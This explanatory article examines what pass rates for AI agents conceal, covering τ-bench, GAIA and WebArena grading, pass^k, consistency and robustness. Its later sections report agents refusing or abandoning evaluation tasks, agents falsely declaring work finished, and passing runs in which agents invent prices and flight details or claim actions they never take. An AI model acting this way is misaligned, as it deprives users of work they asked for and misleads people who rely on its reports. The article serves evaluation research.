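# Pass rates for interactive AI agents: what a single percentage hides, and how guessing inflates it

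## What a pass rate measures and how an agent earns one

A pass rate is the share of attempts at a set of tasks that count as successes, so an agent that succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts has a pass rate of 60%. It is the usual score for interactive agents, which are AI models that work on a task over several steps, using tools or exchanging messages and reacting to what comes back. Developers cite it when they announce new models, academic groups rank agents by it on public leaderboards, and government testers report it.

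*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a closed loop in which it observes its surroundings, tracks the state of the task, chooses an action, carries it out and adjusts to the result. This loop requires a language model and a harness, the software around the model that executes its tool calls, stores information and controls what the model sees. A pass rate therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model can score higher or lower in a different harness.

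### One task, from instruction to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests agents on customer service for an online shop and an airline. In one shop task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi has received an order and wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. A second language model plays Rossi from a written instruction that the agent never sees. The instruction also specifies that Rossi wants everything settled in one go and will accept a keyboard without a backlight if the preferred kind is out of stock. The agent can read and change the shop's database through a set of tools, and it has a policy document with the shop's rules. One rule is that the exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent has to find out every item Rossi wants to exchange before using it.

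A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. In the run that Yao and colleagues print, the agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rossi first mentions "a couple of exchanges" and declines to share an email address, but gives a name and zip code, which the agent uses to find the account. The agent reads the order and then the keyboard catalogue, which has 20 variants, 13 of them in stock. Only two of those 13 are full-size with clicky switches, and neither has the coloured backlight Rossi would like, so Rossi settles for the one with no backlight. The agent asks for confirmation, gets it, and calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone.

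Rossi then brings up the thermostat. The agent finds the one suitable model in stock, gets a second confirmation and calls the exchange tool again. This time the tool returns an error, because the first call had changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The agent passes the case to a human.

Now the grader comes in. A grader is whatever decides whether a run counts as a success: a software test, a string match, a comparison of database states, or another model acting as judge. τ-bench uses a short program with two checks. It compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and it searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. Each check yields 1 or 0, and the run's score is their product:

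r = r_action × r_output

A run passes only if it passes both checks. In the correct ending, one call exchanges both items, but in this run the database shows a new keyboard and the old thermostat. r_action is therefore 0, and the run fails.

### Grading the state and grading the answer

Rossi's task is state-graded, meaning the grader checks what the agent changed in its environment, such as an order, a booking or a file. *AutomationBench* (2026), a benchmark of work across connected business apps, uses only this method. If the agent had to send an email and create a sales lead, the grader checks the sent-mail folder and the lead entries, and the steps the agent took do not affect the score.

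In an answer-graded task, the grader checks the agent's final answer, such as a name, a number, or a yes or no. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions of this sort for general-purpose assistants. One question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The agent has to search, open the right page and read it, but the grader only compares its short final answer with the reference answer, 90.

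Many benchmarks check both what an agent says and what it changes. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks set in working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. One task asks for the customer with the most cancellations, and the agent passes by answering "Samantha Jones". Another asks the agent to post a question about needing a car in New York, and the grader checks that the newest post is in the right forum and contains the right words. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge answers when the correct wording could vary. A later release, WebArena-Verified, uses audited tasks and reference answers. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes its graders as deterministic, meaning that they return the same verdict each time on the same record. A single τ-bench task can also combine both kinds of check.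 In one, a customer wants to return a water bottle or exchange two other items, whichever saves more, and wants to know both savings. To pass, the agent has to file exactly one return and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

When only the answer is scored, a lucky guess earns the same point as a reasoned answer. A question's answer set contains every answer that could plausibly be given to it, and m is the number of answers in the set. The chance level is the expected score from guessing at random. If all m answers are equally likely to be right, it is 1/m, or 50% for a yes-or-no question and 25% for a choice of four. Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA so that its answers would be hard to guess. One of the harder questions requires an astronaut's surname and minutes in space ("White; 5876"), an answer too specific to guess by luck. They contrast this with multiple-choice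 tests, where faulty reasoning can still lead to the correct option.

Checking the state does not eliminate guessing either. If the agent in Rossi's task had remembered the size and the clicky switches but forgotten the backlight, two keyboards would have remained, and choosing between them at random would have been right half the time. The simulated customer might have objected, but not reliably. In another run that Yao and colleagues print, the customer approves the wrong desk lamp without checking its features.

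A no-skill baseline is the pass rate of a policy that lacks the tested skill, such as always giving the most common answer or doing nothing. It is measured by running that policy, whereas the chance level is calculated. The baseline can be high. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

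An agent can also abstain, by declining to answer or handing the task back instead of guessing. Most graders give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower the agent's score. WebArena makes an exception for a few impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop's site does not list, where the agent passes by answering "N/A" or something equivalent. The published rates imply 36 such tasks out of 812. When Zhou and colleagues told a GPT-4 agent to stop if a task seemed impossible, its success on those tasks rose from 44% to 78%. Its overall pass rate fell from 14.41% to 11.70%, because it also gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks.

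### From verdicts to a percentage

Each verdict is a 1 or a 0, and the pass rate is their mean. Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent once on each of the 115 shop tasks and counted 40 failures, so the pass rate was 75/115, or 65.2%. They traced four of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they fixed. The main score they report for the same agent, averaged over at least three runs per task, is 61.2%.

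The two figures differ partly because repeated runs give different results. The simulated customer words the request differently each time, and the agent's replies also vary. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that agents in GAIA search the live web, which makes correctness vary between runs of the same question. A mean over runs doesn't show whether the agent passes the same tasks every time, so Yao and colleagues proposed a separate measure, pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed.

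There is also the luck of which tasks ended up in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool that somebody could have written. The observed pass rate p on n tasks then estimates the agent's rate over the whole pool, with a standard error (the typical size of the miss) of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent passes 60% of 100 tasks, p(1 − p) is 0.24. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0024, and the square root of that is the standard error, about 0.049 or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Halving its width takes four times as many tasks.

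Now suppose a rival scores 65% on the same 100 tasks. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the five-point difference would be about 6.8 points. Miller recommends comparing the agents task by task, which removes the noise that comes from some tasks being hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error drops to about 4.8 points, still almost the size of the lead. Published tables contain much narrower gaps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a public scoreboard for agents, lists the two best results on 165 GAIA questions as 64.8% and 64.2%, or 107 and 106 correct answers, each with a standard error of 3.7 points.

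The simple formula for the standard error is valid only if the tasks are independent, and often they are not. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, about three variations each. Its best GPT-4 agent passed 14.41% of the tasks, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points by the formula. If the agent always passed or failed all variations of a template together, the standard error would be closer to 2.3 points. The actual figure is somewhere in between, since Zhou and colleagues found that the models often passed only one variation of a template. On real reading-comprehension data, Miller found that accounting for such groups could triple the standard error.

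This arithmetic doesn't help if the verdicts are wrong. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page reports known problems in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. Graders also change between releases while the benchmark keeps its name. *When Should an Agent Refresh* (2026) documents this for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In the October 2025 release, the grader for the shop tasks checked the database and the required outputs. In the March 2026 release, it checks the database and a list of statements judged by a language model, but 74 of the 114 tasks have no such statements, so only the database check remains. A 70% pass rate on these tasks therefore means something different in each release.

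### Why the pass rate became the headline

Pass rates are useful because they summarise a large amount of evidence in a single number. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* calls the average pass rate "a useful metric" for understanding what agents can do, but warns that it flattens important detail if used in isolation. The institute, a government body that tests AI models before their release, uses it to follow how capabilities develop in areas such as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. In one set of tests described in the article, agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking exercises and left 6,390 transcripts, which are full records of instructions, comments, tool calls and tool outputs. Many were as long as a novel, so reading them all would take far longer than comparing nine pass rates.

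Pass rates are also cheap to produce once the tasks exist. Yao and colleagues carefully wrote tasks with only one correct outcome so that a program could grade them. Each run of a shop task cost them $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, so running all 115 tasks once would cost about $70. They give a figure of around $200, which looks more like the cost of running them three times.

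Pass rates also make agents easy to compare, because anyone can run a new agent on the same tasks with the same grader and set the result beside older ones. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a study of how to estimate success rates from fewer tasks, used published pass-or-fail outcomes for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark and did not have to rerun any of them. Large differences in pass rates are also meaningful. On GAIA, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% in 2023, against 92% for humans, and two years later the best agents scored near 65% on the public part of the questions. Sampling error could not plausibly explain differences this large.

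A pass rate also gives developers a clear target. They can change the prompt or the harness, run the tasks again, and see whether the rate changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators to report much more than average success, but concedes that average success makes "a clean optimization target".

People use these numbers to choose models, and companies use them to decide which models to release. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model ranked first on FrontierCode, a test of production-quality programming, and on a finance benchmark. The Decoder, a news site, compared the model with its rivals by their scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software repair tasks: 80.3% for Fable 5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) studies how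 buyers can use benchmark accuracy to choose a software engineering agent when running costs are capped. NIST, the US standards agency, says that procurers as well as developers need to know how uncertain benchmark scores are. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that ran until March 31, 2026, the agency wrote that consistent practices for producing these scores "are only beginning to emerge".

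## How averaging hides consistency across runs and tasks

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks many times. Agent A passes the same 60 tasks on every run and fails the other 40. Agent B has a 60% chance of passing each task on each run. Both have a pass rate of 60%. People using agent A could learn which tasks to give it and do the rest themselves, but people using agent B would have to check every result, even on a task it passed the day before.

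The pass^k measure from τ-bench, which counts only tasks where all k runs succeed, separates the two agents. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Both are averaged over tasks. If p is an agent's chance of passing a particular task in one run, and the runs are independent of one another, then

pass^k = mean of p^k

pass@k = mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k

For agent A, p is always 1 or 0, and raising either to a power doesn't change it, so both measures stay at 0.60 for any k. Agent B's probability of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.6^8, or 0.017, while its probability of succeeding at least once in eight tries is 1 − 0.4^8, or 0.999.

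| Runs (k) | Agent A, both measures | Agent B, pass^k | Agent B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.999 |

Real agents fall between A, which has the highest possible pass^k for its pass rate, and B, which has the lowest. Yao and colleagues made pass^k known in 2024, when they found that a GPT-4o agent with a pass rate of about 61% on τ-bench's shop tasks had a pass^8 below 25%. With the same pass rate, an agent like A would have had a pass^8 of 61%, and one like B 1.9%. So GPT-4o could do some of the tasks dependably, but a large part of its pass rate came from tasks it passed only some of the time.

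### Estimating the two measures from a few runs

In practice p is unknown, and an evaluator has only the verdicts. Yao and colleagues give formulas for a task with n runs and c successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The formula for pass^k gives the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and the formula for pass@k gives the share that contain at least one success. The benchmark's score on each metric is the mean over all tasks.

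If an agent succeeds in three of five runs of a task, the five runs make ten pairs. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.30, and one contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.90. Squaring the observed success rate is simpler and gives 0.36, but it overestimates pass^2 on average. If the true success rate is 0.6, squaring averages about 0.41 over many batches of five runs, while counting pairs averages the correct value, 0.36.

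An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single evaluation, especially when n is close to k. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and the evaluator wants pass^8. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains all successes, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Yet if p is 0.8, the true value is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. Nine successes would give an estimate of 20%, ten would give 100%, and seven or fewer would give zero.

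If an agent has a 0.8 chance of passing a task on each run, ten runs give a pass^8 estimate of 100% about 11% of the time, 20% about 27% of the time, 2.2% about 30% of the time and zero the remaining 32%. These estimates average 16.8%, the true value, but the typical error on one task is 30 percentage points. Averaged over 100 such tasks, the error shrinks to about 3 points. A pass^8 score from ten runs per task can therefore be informative for a whole benchmark even though it is close to worthless for any single task.

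Repeated runs also help find broken tasks. While building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent more than 40 times on each shop task and inspected every task with a success rate at or near zero. When an agent never passes a task, the task may be too hard for it, or the answer key may be wrong.

### Why more runs are not more tasks

Five runs on each of 100 tasks produce 500 verdicts. For agent B, each verdict is independent and has the same 60% chance of being a pass, so the standard error can be calculated from all 500, which gives 2.2 percentage points. Using 500 for agent A would badly understate the error. Its last four runs on each task repeat the first exactly, so its standard error is still the 4.9 points of 100 single runs.

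With T tasks and K runs of each, the square of the standard error has two parts:

(variance of p between tasks) / T + (mean of p(1 − p)) / (T × K)

Running each task more times shrinks only the right-hand part, which comes from luck within a task. The left-hand part comes from the choice of tasks, and only adding tasks can reduce it. All of agent A's uncertainty is in the left-hand part, and all of agent B's is in the right-hand part. Extra runs are still useful because they are the only way to tell the two agents apart.

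### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, use a measure that does not depend on a choice of k. They call it outcome consistency. For each task they take the observed success rate p, compute

(2p − 1)²

and average the result over tasks. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes half the time. Agent A scores 1.0. Agent B scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04.

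This formula corrects the one in the study's preprint, which gave wrong results on pass-or-fail data, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Any task on which runs disagreed got a negative score, which the program then set to zero, so four passes in five scored the same as an even split. Four readers independently reported the mistake. Older accounts of the study, with scores from 30% to 75%, predate the correction. Those scores were in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

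The corrected measure overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents when there are few runs, because even a fair coin sometimes lands the same way several times in a row. Agent B would score 0.23 on average from five runs per task and 0.36 from three, instead of 0.04. Princeton University accepts this because it wants to describe the runs it observed, not infer a long-run rate. The measure also gives high scores to agents that fail consistently, so a consistency score means little without the pass rate. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761 for that model. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's GAIA results, the agent with the lowest accuracy of the 15 tested, 12.9%, has a consistency of 0.84, which none of the others exceeds.

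One real agent, GPT-5.2, matches the pass rate of A and B. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% on 26 airline tasks and an outcome consistency of 0.795. The paper describes five runs per task, but these figures fit three, because 60.3% is 47 passes in 78 runs and 0.795 is the score when 20 tasks have the same result in every run and six have mixed results. GPT-5.2 therefore passed 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks every time and 18 or 19 at least once, which makes its pass^3 46% to 50% and its pass@3 69% to 73%. Agent B's figures would be 22% and 94%, so GPT-5.2 was much more like agent A.

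The same figures show the problem with counting runs as tasks. The standard error of GPT-5.2's pass rate would be 5.5 points if the 78 runs were independent, but it is between 8 and 9 points when calculated with the task as the unit.

### Fifteen models under repeated and altered conditions

These scores come from a study by Rabanser and colleagues, the broadest attempt so far to measure what a pass rate omits about an agent's dependability. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran in one harness per benchmark, on 165 GAIA questions and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after an audit of the original 50.

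Besides repeating each task unchanged, the group altered the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o rewrite every instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They made tools fail at random. They also changed the format of the data that tools returned, for example turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM" or renaming a field. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. The study also covers safety, in terms of the harm done when agents break rules, but the group leaves this out of its combined reliability score.

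#### Consistency

Outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, with some of the newest models near the bottom. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Overall consistency also includes how similar the steps and resource use were between runs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while an agent on the open web has many more ways to go wrong.

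The group set the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero for models that allow it. Runs still differed because of factors such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. A small difference early in a run can change the rest of it.

Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. On GAIA, similarity between runs scored from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their sequence. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since two runs with the same sequence must have the same mix, but not the reverse. Resource use, such as time and cost, also varied between runs of the same GAIA question, with a typical spread of a quarter to three-fifths of the average.

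Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the larger models having more ways to solve a task. Higher consistency doesn't necessarily count in a small model's favour, because a weak model that fails most tasks every time also gets a high consistency score.

#### Robustness

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. When tools failed on GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy, and the other kept 62%.

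In the test, a wrapper around the tools triggered a fault in 20% of calls, most often a timeout or a server error. In the code printed in the paper, the wrapper then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery respectively. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in about 2% of calls. So the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that agents cope well with broken tools. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their alterations covered a small part of what happens in deployment and did not include, for instance, changes to software versions or database structure.

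Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy far more. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, so its accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32% when the questions were reworded to look hastily typed. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a misread instruction there still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, whereas on GAIA it can start a different web search.

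Some of the effect may come from the rewriting rather than the agents. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of GPT-4o's versions includes the name Paris, which removes a step the agent was supposed to work out. A rewrite could presumably also make a question harder or drop a detail by accident.

An agent's pass rate can depend on who gives the instructions as well as how they are worded. In *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers with different personalities brought the same tasks to a customer-support agent. On one task the pass rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. The experiment included only 19 conversations, too few to estimate the size of the effect, but it shows that a pass^k score depends on what the evaluator allows to vary between runs.

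#### Predictability

An inconsistent agent would be more useful if it could detect its own failures. Rabanser and colleagues test this in two ways. Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so about 80% of the runs it rates at 80% should be successes. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. If agent B rated every run at 60%, its overall success rate, its calibration would be perfect, but the ratings wouldn't help anyone decide which results to check.

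Calibration has improved in recent models, with Claude models doing particularly well, but discrimination has not kept up. On GAIA, discrimination ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lowest despite being the most accurate agent, at 79.2%. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.567, while Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.720 for its successor, GPT-5.5. Keeping only the highest-confidence τ-bench runs raised accuracy no more than keeping runs at random, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where the advantage was modest.

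Faulty answer keys distort these scores, since an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the key is wrong. For example, on Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is 52.8% on the original 50 airline tasks and 71.8% on the 26 audited tasks, while its predictability score rises from 0.56 to 0.78. Its consistency changes much less, from 0.69 to 0.74.

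#### Harder tasks

GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues mostly found that consistency rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. They think the rises happened because models failed the hard questions every time. They mostly did not find a dip at the middle level, which would be expected if agents always passed easy tasks, always failed hard ones, and had p near one half in between.

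For most models, resource use was less predictable on harder questions. Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on these questions, which the group describes as a "try harder" strategy. Calibration and discrimination fell slightly, with large differences between models, and robustness had no clear relation to difficulty.

#### How far the main finding holds

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over 24 months, accuracy rose rapidly but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest. The combined reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

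Those two ranges are not directly comparable. Robustness makes up a third of the combined score, and no agent averages below 0.84 on it, so that third has little room to rise. Even an agent that succeeds or fails at random, like a coin flip, scores well above zero on outcome consistency. Different scales could make the gap between accuracy and reliability look larger or smaller. Findings on single measures, such as GPT-5.5's low consistency on GAIA or the lack of progress in discrimination there, are sounder because they do not depend on comparing different scales.

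The group also notes that two benchmarks are a small sample of what agents do, and that another harness could have produced a different profile. It adds that setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. The small number of τ-bench tasks also makes models harder to compare. On the 26 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 80.8% differ by the equivalent of one run in 78.

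### The dispute over pass@k

Agent B's pass@8 of 0.999 looks superb, and Brooker objects to this effect in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. Brooker, who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, compares pass@k to rolling dice. If only one face of a twenty-sided die counts as a pass, the pass rate is 5%, but with the same die pass@25 is 72% and pass@100 is 99.4%. Any agent that succeeds occasionally can reach an impressive score with a large enough k.

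Brooker also argues that a user who gets one good result in ten tries will conclude that the agent is junk. And many jobs have several steps that all have to work, so each added step lowers the chance of success. For both reasons, Brooker prefers pass^k.

Brooker does accept pass@k where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is waiting on each attempt. The work of retrying then grows in proportion to k, while the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. The standard case is programming with good unit tests. Yao and colleagues explain that pass@k came into use there to measure whether a model can find a solution at all. With a perfect test and up to eight attempts, agent B would deliver a working result 99.9% of the time, after fewer than two attempts on average. Agent A would gain nothing from retrying. Pass@k is therefore the right measure for a developer deciding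 whether to build such a test.

The benefit of retrying depends on how reliably the checker rejects wrong results. Suppose an agent has a 5% pass rate, like the twenty-sided die, and keeps trying until a checker accepts its result. The checker accepts every correct result but also 5% of wrong ones. On each attempt, the chance of a correct result is 0.05 and the chance of a wrong result being accepted is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Only about 51% of accepted results are therefore correct, however many attempts the agent is allowed, even though its pass@100 is 99.4%.

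Retrying also works only if the failed attempt changed nothing. In the keyboard and thermostat exchange from τ-bench, the agent used up the order's only exchange on the keyboard. The benchmark restores the database before the next run, but a real shop would not. For tasks like this, pass@k includes retries that a real customer could not make.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian replacement called Bayes@N. The evaluator first states how plausible each value of p is (the prior), then updates this with the observed runs and reports a credible interval, a range that contains p with a given probability. For the agent with 8 successes in 10 runs, a prior that treats all values of p as equally plausible gives an updated estimate of 75%, with a 95% credible interval from 48% to 94%. The same calculation gives an estimated pass^8 of 17%, where the counting formula gave 2.2%. But the interval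 for pass^8 runs from 0.3% to 61%, because ten runs are too few to estimate it precisely.

However, the estimate depends on the prior. An evaluator whose prior included ten earlier runs with only two successes would estimate p at 50% from the same data. *Don't Pass@k* acknowledges that people could pick priors to exaggerate performance, and calls for clear documentation and published credible intervals. A Bayesian estimate of the overall pass rate is also still an average, so the evaluator has to make a separate estimate for each task to distinguish agent A from agent B.

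### Whether better agents make consistency redundant

Rabanser and colleagues think measuring capability alone is not enough while agents are far from perfect. They agree that an agent that passes every run of every task is also perfectly consistent, but consider this irrelevant until agents come close to that level.

The objection is stronger than that reply suggests, because consistency has less room to vary as the pass rate rises. At a pass rate of 60%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 0.017 for an agent like B to 0.60 for an agent like A. At 90% the range is 0.43 to 0.90, and at 99% it is 0.92 to 0.99. The range of outcome consistency also narrows, and an agent with a 99% pass rate can't score below 0.96.

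How much the remaining failures matter depends on the scale and the stakes. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day with a 99% pass rate still fails ten times a day. A company can send those requests to a human if the failures are always of the same kind, but not if they are scattered at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course for this, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. Extending the current trend in a straight line would instead bring perfect reliability within three years.

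They also argue that harder benchmarks will keep replacing the ones that agents have mastered, so measured accuracy will stay well below 100%. That is a good reason for benchmark designers to keep measuring consistency. It matters less to a company with a fixed list of jobs, which may see its agent's pass rate on that list approach 100% while scores on new benchmarks stay low. The company would still have trouble proving that its agent is reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and repeating the same 26 tasks would not provide independent runs.

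## What a pass or fail verdict leaves out of a run

The τ-bench run in which the agent exchanged Yusuf Rossi's keyboard but not the thermostat scored 0, although the agent made only one mistake. It would also have scored 0 if the agent had refused to help Rossi at all or had returned the whole order by mistake. Similarly, a run scores 1 if the database ends up correct, whether the agent followed every shop rule or broke several.

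### Why a run failed

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives the full results of the study of 6,390 hacking transcripts. The nine models came from two unnamed developers, and each attempted every task ten times. In each task the agent had to find a hidden string of text, called a flag, and submit it with a tool that accepted any number of guesses. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, used 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) or ran out of room for more text. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

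Staff at the institute read a sample of failed runs and then used a program to search the transcripts. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The agent typically entered its refusal in the submit tool, was told it was not the flag, and refused again. It called the tool 60,000 times in 710 runs. The grader recorded all these runs as failures to hack the target.

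Another model, B5, refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% of its transcripts contained a warning that the request had broken the developer's usage policy. The AI Security Institute's shorter summary attributes the 10% and the 30% to two different agents, but in the full study both figures are for B5, and B4's refusals are in addition to these.

Several agents gave up. The institute had GPT-4.1 label the agents' messages on ten tasks that no model solved. Three of the models declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20% to 60% of their messages. A fourth model wrote a farewell letter to "my dearest friend" about an insurmountable obstacle. The newest model from each developer hardly ever did any of this. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their messages, although their instructions required one every turn.

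Some of these failures have causes other than a lack of ability. A refusal usually comes from safety training and doesn't show whether the model could have found the flag. An agent that stops calling tools may only need a better prompt, since, as Guo and colleagues argue, performance is a property of the model and harness together. Sometimes the test itself is faulty. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that on three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though the obstacle may not have caused the failure.

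Suppose an agent passes 35 of 100 runs and refuses 30. Its pass rate is 35%, but it passed half of the 70 runs it attempted. Without refusals it might have passed anywhere from 35 to 65 runs, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could do. A company buying the agent needs the 35% figure, because refused jobs don't get done. A government tester who wants to know what a criminal could achieve by getting around the refusals needs the pass rate without refusals, which can't be calculated from the verdicts. The institute says it is unclear whether its models would have solved more tasks without these problems.

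An experiment can sometimes separate the causes of failure. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulations based on real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care, such as a new walker, by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. The agent missed at least one required outcome in 1,053 runs. In 71% of these it declared the case finished while work remained, and in only 21% it reached the limit of 150 actions. When the researchers gave two of the models a working route through each case, their pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. Both models could carry out a plan but often couldn't find one, which could not be inferred from the original pass rates alone.

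### Successes reached through a faulty procedure

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied the runs that τ-bench passes. They work at Amadeus, a travel technology company, and use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state while breaking a rule on the way. They ran three models four times on each shop and airline task, and then applied six further checks:

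- Policy compliance: the agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- Policy faithfulness: what the agent told the customer about the rules was true.
- Execution consistency: the agent did what it said it had done.
- Data faithfulness: the agent reported prices, dates and other data correctly.
- Intent adherence: the agent respected the customer's stated preferences.
- Question fulfilment: the agent answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

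Each check yields 1 or 0. The stricter score multiplies the original verdict by all six results, so a single violation turns a pass into a fail.

| Agent | Shop, original | Shop, stricter | Airline, original | Airline, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of passes contained a violation, depending on the model and domain. Mistral beat Kimi on the shop tasks under the original score but lost to it under the stricter one. The models also broke different rules. Mistral invented prices and flight details, while GPT-5 sometimes promised an action, got the customer's approval and never carried it out. The stricter score lowered consistency most. GPT-5 passed 58% of shop tasks on all four attempts under the original score but only 24% under the stricter one,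 and the other two models fell below 5%.

GPT-5, which ranked first, was also the judge. It read each transcript together with the company's policy and the reference solution, and reported violations turn by turn. The group checked all 131 faulty airline passes by hand and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, so most of the reported violations were real. But this check couldn't reveal violations the judge had missed, and GPT-5 could have missed more of its own than of other models'.

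The size of the problem also depends on what counts as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one violation in 48 (83%) of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on τ²-bench. However, one of the rules forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. The agent broke this rule in 128 of 140 runs, though few customers would notice or care. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own score, which treats all violations as equally serious.

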